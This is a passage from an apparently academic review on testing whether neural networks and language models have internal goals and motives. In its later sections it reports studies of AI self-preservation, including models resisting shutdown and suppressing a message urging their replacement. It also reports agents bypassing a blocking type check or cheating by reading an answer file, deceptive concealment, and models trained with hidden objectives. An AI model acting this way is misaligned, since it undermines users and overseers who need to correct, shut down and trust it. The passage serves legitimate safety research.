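| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each type came from only 25 designs, which the researchers rotated and reflected. The results of random edits also varied a lot between random probes. Even so, the real edits had a large effect, and general disruption doesn't explain it, because a disrupted network would not go on to solve the level.

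The edits changed the route, but the boxes still ended up on the targets, so the outcome was stable under a change to the network's activations. This result shows that the network has a plan and uses it, but it doesn't identify a state that represents the outcome.

Bush and colleagues also changed the board mid-game. In five hand-made examples, they added a wall across the planned route after the agent's first step, and within a few steps the decoded plan switched to a longer route around it. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shortcut, and the plan changed in three. They conjecture that in the other two, the network treated its plan as finished and stopped searching. Ten chosen examples can't establish how often it replans. But walls never appeared or vanished during training, so the agent is unlikely to have learned these responses case by case.

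Timing provides more evidence of search. In another set of levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that contains a box the agent needs to reach. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but to do so when it was 14 squares long, it needed to stand still for three steps first. A search that extends a route a little at a time would take longer on a longer corridor, but there is no obvious reason why a stored response would.

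Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler description of a network with the same design. In 59 of its 96 CNN channels, the activations themselves are the plan. For example, in a channel for "right", a high value at a square means that a box there will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Part of the difference comes from erasing more channels, but erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the share by 41.3%.

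Editing these CNN channels also gave better control than editing along a probe's direction. Channel edits to the plan for boxes produced the intended move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probe edits. For the plan of the agent's own movements, channel edits succeeded 53.2% of the time and probe edits 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to CNN channels that merely correlate with the plan.

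Tracing the network's connections showed that it builds its plan by extending routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a few squares at a time. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

Under this mechanism, the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects a box to a target sooner. The activations that make up the plan don't represent a route's length. An outside observer could easily conclude that the agent values short routes, since training also penalised it for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent take the longer route by exploiting the fact that it follows whichever route connects first.

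They conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The evidence of search is strong. Whether the network has an internal goal under the working definition depends more on its record of where the targets are, since it builds its routes backward from those locations. If someone edited that record to mark an ordinary square as a target, and the network then pushed a box onto that square, going around walls to do it, the record would have the same role as the stored position in G.

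### Probe directions that changed nothing

The approach that worked in Sokoban failed in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to play the game. It had about 5 million weights. They hoped to find the network's representation of its current goal and replace it with a representation of another goal.

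Simple probes on the network's activations predicted with high accuracy what the agent was pursuing, but probes given only the agent's observation, including what it was carrying, did just as well. For example, if an agent with no wood is standing next to a tree, its next action is easy to guess. The probes' accuracy was therefore no evidence that the network had computed a goal. Adding the probes' directions to the activations also didn't change what the agent pursued. The network might still have stored a goal in a form that these probes couldn't detect.

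The researchers had more success with weights, the permanent numbers that training adjusts. They retrained copies of the agent on other tasks, such as hunting cows, and transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to do the new task as well as the retrained copy. This is weaker evidence about the original agent than it might seem, because the transplanted weights came from a network trained on the new task and may have carried the new behaviour with them. The researchers interpret the results to mean that the agent has reflexes tied to particular tasks, which retraining can strengthen, and no general goal-seeking mechanism that could be redirected to a new goal.

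### When text and activations disagree

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an experimenter can edit this text as well as the activations. The model rereads the text as it goes along, so the text works like the driver's notebook in the earlier table of channels. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited both the text and the activations in GPT-OSS-20B, the model that Arghal and colleagues tested on grids. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square.

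The text edit combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different move. The model then had to answer immediately. Across 396 such pairs, it gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move it had originally chosen after the inserted reasoning, depending on how much of that reasoning was included. The move it had originally chosen in response to the prompt got only 13% to 17%.

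Adding a single sentence could change the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues added a claim that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and it switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

The experiment edited activations at the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) of the reasoning so far. A probe at those tokens predicted how settled the model's choice was with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 when using only the length of the reasoning.

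| Activation edit | Model chose the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of the activations with values from another decision | 0% |
| Replace all activations at the 12 tokens with those from another decision | 20.8%, in the best layer |

An experimenter would conclude that this agent is easy to redirect after editing only the text, but hard to redirect after editing only these activations. Part of the explanation is that the probe measured how settled the choice was, not which move the model had chosen, so there was little reason to expect that changing what it measured would change the move. The edits also left all the earlier reasoning in place, so the model could still use it. Okcu and colleagues point out that their negative result covers only the edits they tried and doesn't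 show that the model makes no use of the information.

The text edit shows what controls the next move, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent has a goal. Reasoning from another decision may put the agent on a different square, and G would also go wrong if someone replaced its record of its own position. A better test would transplant reasoning that gives the agent's correct position but a different destination, then check whether the model navigates there.

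The gap in the paper's title is the difference in value between the model's move and the best move, given beliefs inferred with probes and values inferred with inverse reinforcement learning. The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 afterwards, even though the probes read the agent's position less accurately after reasoning. However, the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's moves in test situations before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Some of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model values. In three cases, which are more direct evidence of a gap, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to walk into it.

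### Decodable information and used information

Information is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activations, and *causally used* if the network's behaviour depends on it. Activations contain a lot of information that follows from the input, as they did in Craftax, and a probe can extract it even if no later part of the network uses it.

If an edit doesn't change behaviour, that doesn't prove the network isn't using the edited information. If a network keeps eleven copies of a location, changing one may have no effect because the other ten still hold the old value. The experimenter may also have edited the wrong layer, as the Heist results show, or made too small a change. As in the devaluation test in animals, a change in behaviour is much easier to interpret than the lack of one.

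### Edits that put the network in an unnatural state

A successful edit can also mislead us about how the network normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common editing methods often create activations unlike any that the network produces by itself. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But the edit may also produce the expected behaviour by activating a pathway that the network never normally uses.

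Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers could switch off a pathway to test whether an edit relied on it. In one task, the models had to choose between "he" and "she", and the researchers used a standard method to search for edits that produced the desired answer. With the more easily detectable kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful edits on this task got most of their effect from the planted pathways.

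On this task, two common measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance at identifying these edits. A better check was to hold the later neurons within the range they have when the model gives the same answer normally, and measure how much of the effect disappears. This check was less reliable for pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

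It is less clear how often successful edits rely on abnormal activity in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed signs of it. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. That experiment tested verb agreement and prevented the search from using the most obvious directions.

The edits in the maze experiments might also have worked through an abnormal pathway. Mini and colleagues chose the value +5.5 by trying different sizes of edit on one maze. However, they got similar effects by copying activations from real runs, which are values the network produces by itself, and by moving the real cheese, so an abnormal pathway is unlikely. In Heist, setting activations to zero kept them within their normal range, but most successful edits at a single location needed values more extreme than 99.9% of those in normal play.

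### More than one causal description

If an edit works and the network stays in a natural state, the result fits the description "this state is the goal", but other descriptions may fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested how many descriptions can fit one network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One small network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether each input is 1 while the other is 0. This network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, but the researchers found 85 different parts of it that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, each part had more than 500 consistent interpretations as a set of logic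 gates. The researchers also tested two particular algorithms by changing a step of the algorithm and making the matching change in the network. Both algorithms passed every test, and there were 159 ways in all to match them to the network's neurons.

Fewer descriptions fit networks that had learned several tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

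Another difficulty is that matching a description to a network requires a translation between the network's activations and the description's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In their experiments, with a flexible enough translation, untrained language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

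The table policy on the grid shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives every possible arrangement of agent, walls and goal a serial number, and looks up its move under that number. An experimenter with a codebook that matches numbers to arrangements could decode the current number, change the goal's position in that arrangement to (1,5), and write the new arrangement's number back into the policy. The policy would then go to (1,5) from anywhere, around any wall, just as G does after an edit. But the experimenter needs the codebook to identify the goal's position, because nothing in the policy represents it separately from the rest of the arrangement.

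The usual remedy is to allow only simple translations, in particular *linear* ones, which treat a variable as a direction in the activations. Sutter and colleagues show that this avoids the problem, but they point out that it assumes networks store information linearly and cite evidence that some don't. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model both uses and stores non-linearly.

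The cheese edit does well by this standard. Its translation only rescales a 16 by 16 grid to the size of the maze. Rescaling is far too simple to find a route, so the network must be finding the route itself.

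## Experiments and case investigations on language models' motives

Researchers could change any number inside the maze network and then watch where it went. Companies rarely let outsiders do this with their best language models, and outside artificial settings such as grid worlds, a language model's goal would not be a location on a map. But language models take in their instructions and much of their information as text, so an experimenter can tell a model that its operators disagree with it, or plan to replace it, and compare its behavior with what it does when it isn't told this. The aim is to identify the model's *motive*, meaning the goal, if any, that it was pursuing when it took a particular action.

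### Twelve factors in eleven scenarios

Researchers have staged scenarios in which language models resisted retraining or blackmailed people when threatened with replacement. Critics called these demonstrations anecdotal and said they lacked proper controls. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger and better controlled experiment that they ran at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

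The researchers built 11 scenarios in which a model could engage in *unsanctioned behaviour*, meaning that it acts on its own initiative against norms or what people intended. In one, an assistant decides which workplace messages the chief executive needs to see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the model may fail to send it. The researchers avoided the word "misaligned" because it suggests that the model's values differ from people's, and their observations often had other plausible explanations.

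They then varied 12 factors, which they sorted into two groups.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the model a goal | Whether the instructions warn against misaligned behaviour |
| Whether the model's goal conflicts with what people want | Whether the instructions encourage acting alone or consulting people |
| Whether people plan to replace or restrict the model | How the instructions say to reason about the task |
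| Whether people will review its actions | How much irrelevant material the scenario contains |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose | The date on which the scenario takes place |
| Whether the model's reasoning is supposedly private | The label that marks off the model's reasoning |

Deciding which factors are strategic relies on the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that almost any goal gives an agent reason to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying in operation. A factor counts as strategic if it changes how useful the unsanctioned action would be to an agent with a goal, so a threat of replacement is strategic but the date isn't. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this sorting as a judgement call.

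In each run, they set every factor at random and independently of the others. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models and fitted the equation

ln(odds of unsanctioned behaviour) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

where b is the starting level for a given model in a given scenario, and each c is what one factor's setting adds or subtracts. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 takes a rate of 10% to about 14%, and a rate of 50% to 60%.

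Giving the model a goal and creating a goal conflict had the largest effects among the strategic factors. Each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5, according to UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* Järviniemi and colleagues also examined each model in each scenario separately and found that, where these two factors had a clear effect, they increased the odds in 92% of cases. They take this consistency as a sign of a general tendency, since a quirk of one model or one scenario would not recur so often.

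The instructions supplied the goal, so the tendency need not reflect goals of the model's own. A model that does whatever its instructions emphasise would also behave this way. The unsanctioned behaviour was also not always sinister. Goal conflict had the largest effects on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models in the scenario about the chip purchase. They almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but when there was one they often asked the user for clarification first, which could be a sensible response to a tense situation.

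Of the factors in this experiment, whether the action would work is the most like contingency degradation, in which experimenters make a rat's lever useless. An agent that suppresses a message to prevent a decision should lose interest if the decision will go ahead anyway, but this factor had little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that the models were responding to prominent features of the story rather than to the consequences of their actions. However, the scenarios often described goal conflicts over several paragraphs and were subtler about whether an action would work, so some models may not have noticed. The negative result is hard to interpret without knowing what the models believed, just as a rat may fail a test because the experimenter misjudged what it wanted.

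The early scenarios produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues revised them until some appeared. This risked a form of circular reasoning. If someone revises a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat was irrelevant, because the scenario was selected for an unusually high rate of misbehaviour. The researchers reduced this problem by testing their revisions on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They couldn't make the scenarios typical of ordinary use, though, and the Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they might be in a test.

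### What it means for half of behaviour to be strategic

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each improved the equation's fit to the data. Let A be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B the improvement from the non-strategic factors alone, and C the improvement from all 12. The strategic share is then

(A + (C − B)) / 2C

This averages what the strategic factors contribute alone and what they add once the others are included. If A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100, the share is 55%.

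The actual share was slightly over half across the 17 models with enough data, and between 30% and 70% for most of them. It didn't clearly rise or fall with capability, although more capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict.

UK AISI points out that a different choice of factors might have given a different split, so the result doesn't show that language models are half goal-directed. If the researchers had replaced the date, which hardly mattered, with another influential instruction that raised B to 100 and C to 150, the strategic share would have dropped from 55% to 37% without any change in the models.

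The effects of individual factors are more informative, but they are ambiguous in the same way as other behavioral tests. If goal conflict makes a model delete more messages, the model may be pursuing a goal, or the conflict may just draw its attention to the option of deleting them. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't formulate and compare explicit models of what the systems believed and wanted.

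### Investigating a single incident

A company can't learn from averages over 600,000 runs why its coding agent deleted a file this morning. *Model forensics* is the investigation of such incidents, mainly to distinguish misalignment, in which the model knew it was going against the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it caused harm without realising.

In *Model Incrimination* (2026), investigators first read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting, to form hypotheses about its motive. They then change the prompt or environment in ways that should affect the behaviour if a hypothesis is true. Because the chain of thought may be misleading, reading it is not enough to establish which hypothesis is right.

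In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to add an automatic check for type errors (mismatches between kinds of data) to a software library and then commit a small file (save it to the project's permanent record). The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could either fix the errors or violate its instructions by using a workaround, and it chose the workaround in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing everything would be a lot of work, which suggested that it was motivated to avoid effort.

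If this was the motive, the model should have used workarounds less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The investigators reduced the number of errors, and the rate of workarounds fell smoothly. This rules out a habit of always bypassing the check, but not a reactive rule that makes a workaround more likely when the list of errors is longer.

The model might also have misunderstood the task and thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when the investigators asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. This is weaker evidence against a misunderstanding than it seems, because a model can judge its own conduct differently during a task. In another experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking had to guess a number using unreliable hints but could cheat by reading the answer from a file. When researchers asked it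 about its own cheating afterwards, it called the cheating legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did so when they described the cheating in the third person.

Finally, a model that knew the user would disapprove of its workaround might try to hide it. The investigators let Kimi K2 Thinking choose how broadly someone would review its work, where only a broad review would reveal the workaround. It didn't choose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after fixing the errors. Even if it knew the user would disapprove, it may have found the choice confusing, suspected a test, or been unwilling to add a cover-up to the workaround. The investigators concluded that it really did prefer less effort, based on a change they had predicted and then saw, but they found no substantial evidence that it knew it was defying the user.

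Changing who would be affected can help distinguish motives that usually lead to the same action. In another investigation, researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a later model, to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files revealed that its main client was using the product to track an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. If its only motive were to expose the abuse, it should have warned a regulator or a reporter at least as often. But it warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and a landlord in 11%. It seems to have been trying to protect people who were about to make a financial decision.

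That can't have been its only concern, because removing the ethically troubling content cut warnings to investors from 65% to 35%, much more than any other single change did. When the model had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors every time, legal compliance in 97% of runs and ethics in 84%. Its stated reasons were real considerations, but how often it mentioned each one didn't reliably indicate how much that reason mattered.

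### When apparent resistance to shutdown vanished

A model that interferes with its own shutdown looks as if it wants to survive. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. Some, OpenAI's o3 in particular, interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish.

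In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why. They built a similar environment and read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whenever the model failed to comply after a warning that it must accept a shutdown, its reasoning mentioned finishing the problems or saving its progress. This suggested that two of its instructions conflicted and it was unclear which took priority. They tested this by changing the instructions and the timing, with 1,000 runs of each version. They counted only an immediate request for the next problem as compliance, so a run in which the model looked around before making the request counted as a failure.

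| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A warning that it must accept a shutdown | 84% |
| A clear statement that accepting the shutdown has priority | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The statement about priority also eliminated resistance in 500 runs each of o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

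The last row of the table is the most informative about motive. If the model's goal were survival, it should resist after the task as well as during it. Instead, it stopped resisting once the task was done, as expected if its goal were to finish the task. This resembles the test of intention by Ward and colleagues, in which a system stops doing something once its intended outcome is guaranteed. The result is also consistent with a habit of working until the task is done, since that habit would no longer apply after the task.

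Some critics thought "ambiguity" understated the result. In their view, the model had worked out that a shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal, and the same reasoning could lead a more capable model to resist shutdown for many other goals. Clear instructions may have outweighed this reasoning without removing it. One of the investigators replied that protecting a particular task is different from a general tendency to seek survival. The experiment shows at most that the model protected its task, although it doesn't rule out the general tendency.

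Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it, even when they gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried those instructions in their environment and confirmed that they worked less well than the ones Rajamanoharan and Nanda had written. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) extended the experiments to 13 models and more than 100,000 runs, and several models still sometimes interfered with the shutdown. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The instruction's effect was therefore not stable even when only its position in the text input changed. Both a strong drive to survive and a firm commitment to being shut down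 should be less sensitive than this to the wording and position of a sentence.

### One edit can change several things

Edits to a prompt tend to change more than the factor of interest. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda clarified which instruction had priority, they also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it sometimes stopped acting altogether, mistaking this for the way to accept the shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from clarifying how to comply. The new wording also made the order to comply more forceful, so a model with a weak preference for survival and a stronger tendency to obey would have produced the same results.

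An edit can also have little effect even when the factor it changes matters. In the investigation of the email to investors, changing the company's location from Myanmar to Sweden reduced warnings only from 65% to 59%, a difference that chance could explain. But after the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change reduced warnings from 19% to 3%. The location mattered, but the other reasons had been enough to produce a warning without it.

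One remedy is to make several edits that have little in common except the factor of interest. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such investigations with a system called CHIVE. An AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users, runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts, and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 answers to each version of the prompt.

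In one example, Google's Gemma model explained a random-number function whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were named "a" and "b". The names that caused the mistake were those that suggested a range. "Upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. These additional results count against two other explanations for the effect of the first edit, that shorter names help or that Gemma has trouble with the words "max" and "min".

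Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's activations help predict the results of such experiments. They gave an AI predictor the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed by at most 15. They used other AI models to filter out edits that changed several things at once and behaviour that varied for no apparent reason.

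Some predictors could also use one of three tools that describe activations in words, but none improved the predictions. This held for both target models and for predictors from three companies, and leaving out the filters didn't change the overall result.

The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but both were normally already visible in the conversation. The predictor needed evidence about whether the feature caused the behaviour. One tool's output stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The tools found decodable information but didn't show whether the model used it to produce the behaviour.

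The tools may still be useful for studying motives. The researchers let the predictors read activations but not edit them, since an edit could have revealed the answer directly. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and something like concealment may have a clearer representation. The same kinds of tool had also helped in tests on models with planted objectives. Still, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive until someone has tested them with an intervention. For example, evidence from activations that a model "viewed its action as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have acted differently had it viewed the action as illegitimate.

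They also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved, even at predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer, without being trained on that task. Such a model might be more useful to an investigator than one that only gives a reason for what it did. But it could have learned general patterns about which edits matter, so its success wouldn't show that it can observe its own motives.

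### From a misleading answer to an objective of the model's own

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates four claims that people often confuse: that a model gave a misleading answer, that it preferred that answer, that it preferred it because of the advantage of misleading someone, and that the objective behind it was the model's own. Evidence for an earlier claim doesn't establish a later one. The paper illustrates this with a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it makes the trade and denies having done so. Someone who saw only those runs might call the machine deceitful, although nothing in it connects the denial with the trade.

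A language model's answer may differ from its preference because the model assigns probabilities to possible next words and then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Shkolnikov tested this in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B by asking simple factual questions about records that the models could see. In many cases, the picking procedure excluded the less likely answer. Where it left the false answer possible, about one answer in five was false, and the model had sometimes given the true answer a higher probability. An investigator with a single transcript could therefore mistake a false answer picked by chance for evidence of a motive.

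Asking a model afterwards why it acted may not reveal its motive. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options in secret and reply only that they had done so. All runs were identical up to that point, so any secret choice would have been the same in every run. Yet when later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave different answers in different runs. When the text had specified the secret choice beforehand, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. The models could therefore keep track of a choice, but they also reported choices they had never made. Similarly, a model may construct an explanation after it acts rather than remember its reason for acting.

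Shkolnikov tested whether the models preferred a misleading answer because it would mislead, using a scenario in which a simulated trader acts on a tip and a manager later asks about it. In some versions, the manager already knew about the tip, so denying it couldn't mislead. With no money at stake, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is evidence that what the manager knows affects the answer, which a fixed tendency to say "no" wouldn't explain.

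The size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was phrased positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively. If the models were calculating the advantage of misleading someone, the results should be similar for both phrasings. Their answers seem to depend on what the manager knows, but in a way that is tied to particular wording.

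Shkolnikov next gave the trader an objective of maximising returns. This should increase concealment when concealment protects profits and reduce it when concealment loses them. With positively worded questions, it increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 points respectively in Gemma and by 9 and 4 points in Qwen. The models may have been imitating a ruthless trader without working out what would serve the trader's objective. But checks suggested that they hadn't clearly distinguished the more profitable answer, so this part of the experiment can't show whether imitation explains the results.

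In the last experiment, some prompts gave the trader an objective and a reason to conceal the tip, and others also spelled out a tactic for concealing it. Spelling out the tactic increased concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The models therefore didn't reliably work out the tactic from the objective, which a capable planner would have done. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment has shown that a model has a deceptive objective of its own, because the objective could always have come from the prompt or the training data.

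That standard is very demanding, because everything a trained network does comes from its design, training and inputs. A history of outside causes therefore can't by itself show that an objective isn't the network's own. On Dretske's account, an objective acquired in training could well belong to the network. The working definition of an internal goal doesn't depend on origin. But origin matters for prediction, because an objective from the prompt should disappear when the prompt changes, whereas one from training may remain.

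### Prompts that select a character

The ruthless trader illustrates a broader explanation for unstable motives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares language models to authors. In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict text by people and about fictional characters, so it learns to simulate many *personas*, each with its own beliefs and goals. Later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. On this view, changing a prompt may lead the model to portray a different character, rather than reveal how a single agent pursues a fixed goal in new circumstances.

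The view explains some otherwise puzzling results. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, it expressed a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was much the same in both cases, but inserting security flaws suggests a malicious character when nobody asked for them and an obliging one when somebody did. In another experiment, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that the model's later training encouraged this goal.

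The persona view could also explain why, in *Propensity Inference*, goal conflict mattered more than whether an action would work. Conflict between an AI and its operators is a familiar plot, and the model may have continued it in the usual way. But a threat to replace the AI is an equally familiar plot, and the effects of threats were less consistent. Unless the persona view can predict which plots will matter before the experiment, it is only an after-the-fact explanation.

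One reply is that a character's goal can still be a goal. A novelist may have no interest in the family fortune that a villain is after, but readers who know the villain wants it can predict what the villain will do. Marks and colleagues accept this and argue that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, even if not to the network that simulates it. The persona view is therefore more a claim about where the goal is and when it is active than a denial that it exists.

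Researchers also found a pattern of activations inside GPT-4o that became stronger after training had made the model broadly harmful. The pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening or weakening it made harmful behaviour more or less common, so the pattern helped cause that behaviour. If the pattern represents a malicious character, it would meet only part of the working definition of an internal goal, because a character isn't an outcome. Researchers would also need to identify a state that represents what the character is trying to achieve, and show that changing it redirects the character's plans.

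Marks and colleagues leave open whether personas fully explain the model's behaviour. The network might only simulate the Assistant, or it might have goals of its own and portray the Assistant as a means to them. Prompt experiments could help distinguish a goal from a role by changing the incentives while keeping the characters and tone the same, and then the reverse. If behaviour followed the incentives through many changes of role, a single role would explain it poorly.

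### Dependence on readable reasoning

In the type-error and shutdown cases, investigators formed their hypotheses by reading what the models had written before acting. A tool that could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about a model's behaviour wouldn't fully replace this reading, because investigators would first have to think of the right question. Few people would have guessed, without reading Gemini's reasoning, that the model sometimes took the shutdown message to be part of the puzzle.

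If future models write down less of their reasoning, investigators will still be able to edit prompts and count the results, but they will find it harder to decide which edits to try.

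## Tests on systems whose objective is known, and what agreement between channels adds

Investigators concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking preferred less effort, but they had no known answer to check this against. Doctors check a new test for an infection by trying it on patients known to have the infection and patients known not to have it. Researchers can check a test for goals in the same way, using systems whose objectives are known.

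A goal test's *false-negative rate* is the share of systems with a goal that it misses, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of systems without a goal in which it finds one. Measuring false negatives requires systems with a known goal, like policy G, while measuring false positives requires systems that run on a known pattern, like R. Most language models with planted objectives were built to measure false negatives. *Pando* (2026) comes closer to providing models for measuring false positives. It trained language models to make yes-or-no decisions by following a decision tree to test whether tools that read activations help recover the rule. A test that found a goal in such a model would probably be wrong.

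### One planted objective or many habits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted an objective in a language model, trained it to keep the objective secret, and had four teams investigate. Three teams found it. The objective was to please *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. Both teams trained in three stages:

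1. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate, however unsuitable.
2. They trained it to exploit these biases in its answers, but left five of them out of this stage.
3. They trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

The model had seen documents stating that reward models had the five omitted biases, but the second stage gave it no practice in exploiting them. If that stage had only taught it a separate habit for each of the other biases, it would have no reason to start exploiting these five. But a model that had learned to do whatever reward models score highly could combine that objective with the information in the documents. In the replication, the second stage made the model exploit the omitted biases more often. This resembles outcome devaluation, in which a rat has to combine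 two things it learned on separate occasions.

The result favours one objective over a list of habits, but the model may instead have learned a broader habit of doing whatever those documents described, without any objective concerning reward models. A further experiment tested this by putting news articles in the prompt, one of which reported a new preference and attributed it either to a reward model or to somebody else, such as a mathematician. A model with the objective of pleasing reward models should adopt the preference more often when it is attributed to a reward model. In the original model, the difference in adoption rates between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama version it grew only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped.

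The training method also strongly affected which biases the model exploited. The replication's second stage trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. When Sheshadri and colleagues used the better answers alone, the model exploited the practised biases more, but the omitted ones less, than it had after training on the documents. They suspect that their filter let through some answers that could have used an omitted bias but didn't, and that these taught the model not to use it. Two models can therefore exploit the same practised biases but differ on the omitted ones.

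Behaviour can also spread to new cases for reasons nobody understands. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small language model to put its final answers to maths problems in a box, then asked it questions unrelated to maths.

| What the training answers contained | Boxed answers to non-maths questions |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
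| Boxed answers after a sentence saying that the model always boxes them | 94.5% |
| Boxed answers after a sentence saying that the question is one of a larger set | 62.5% |

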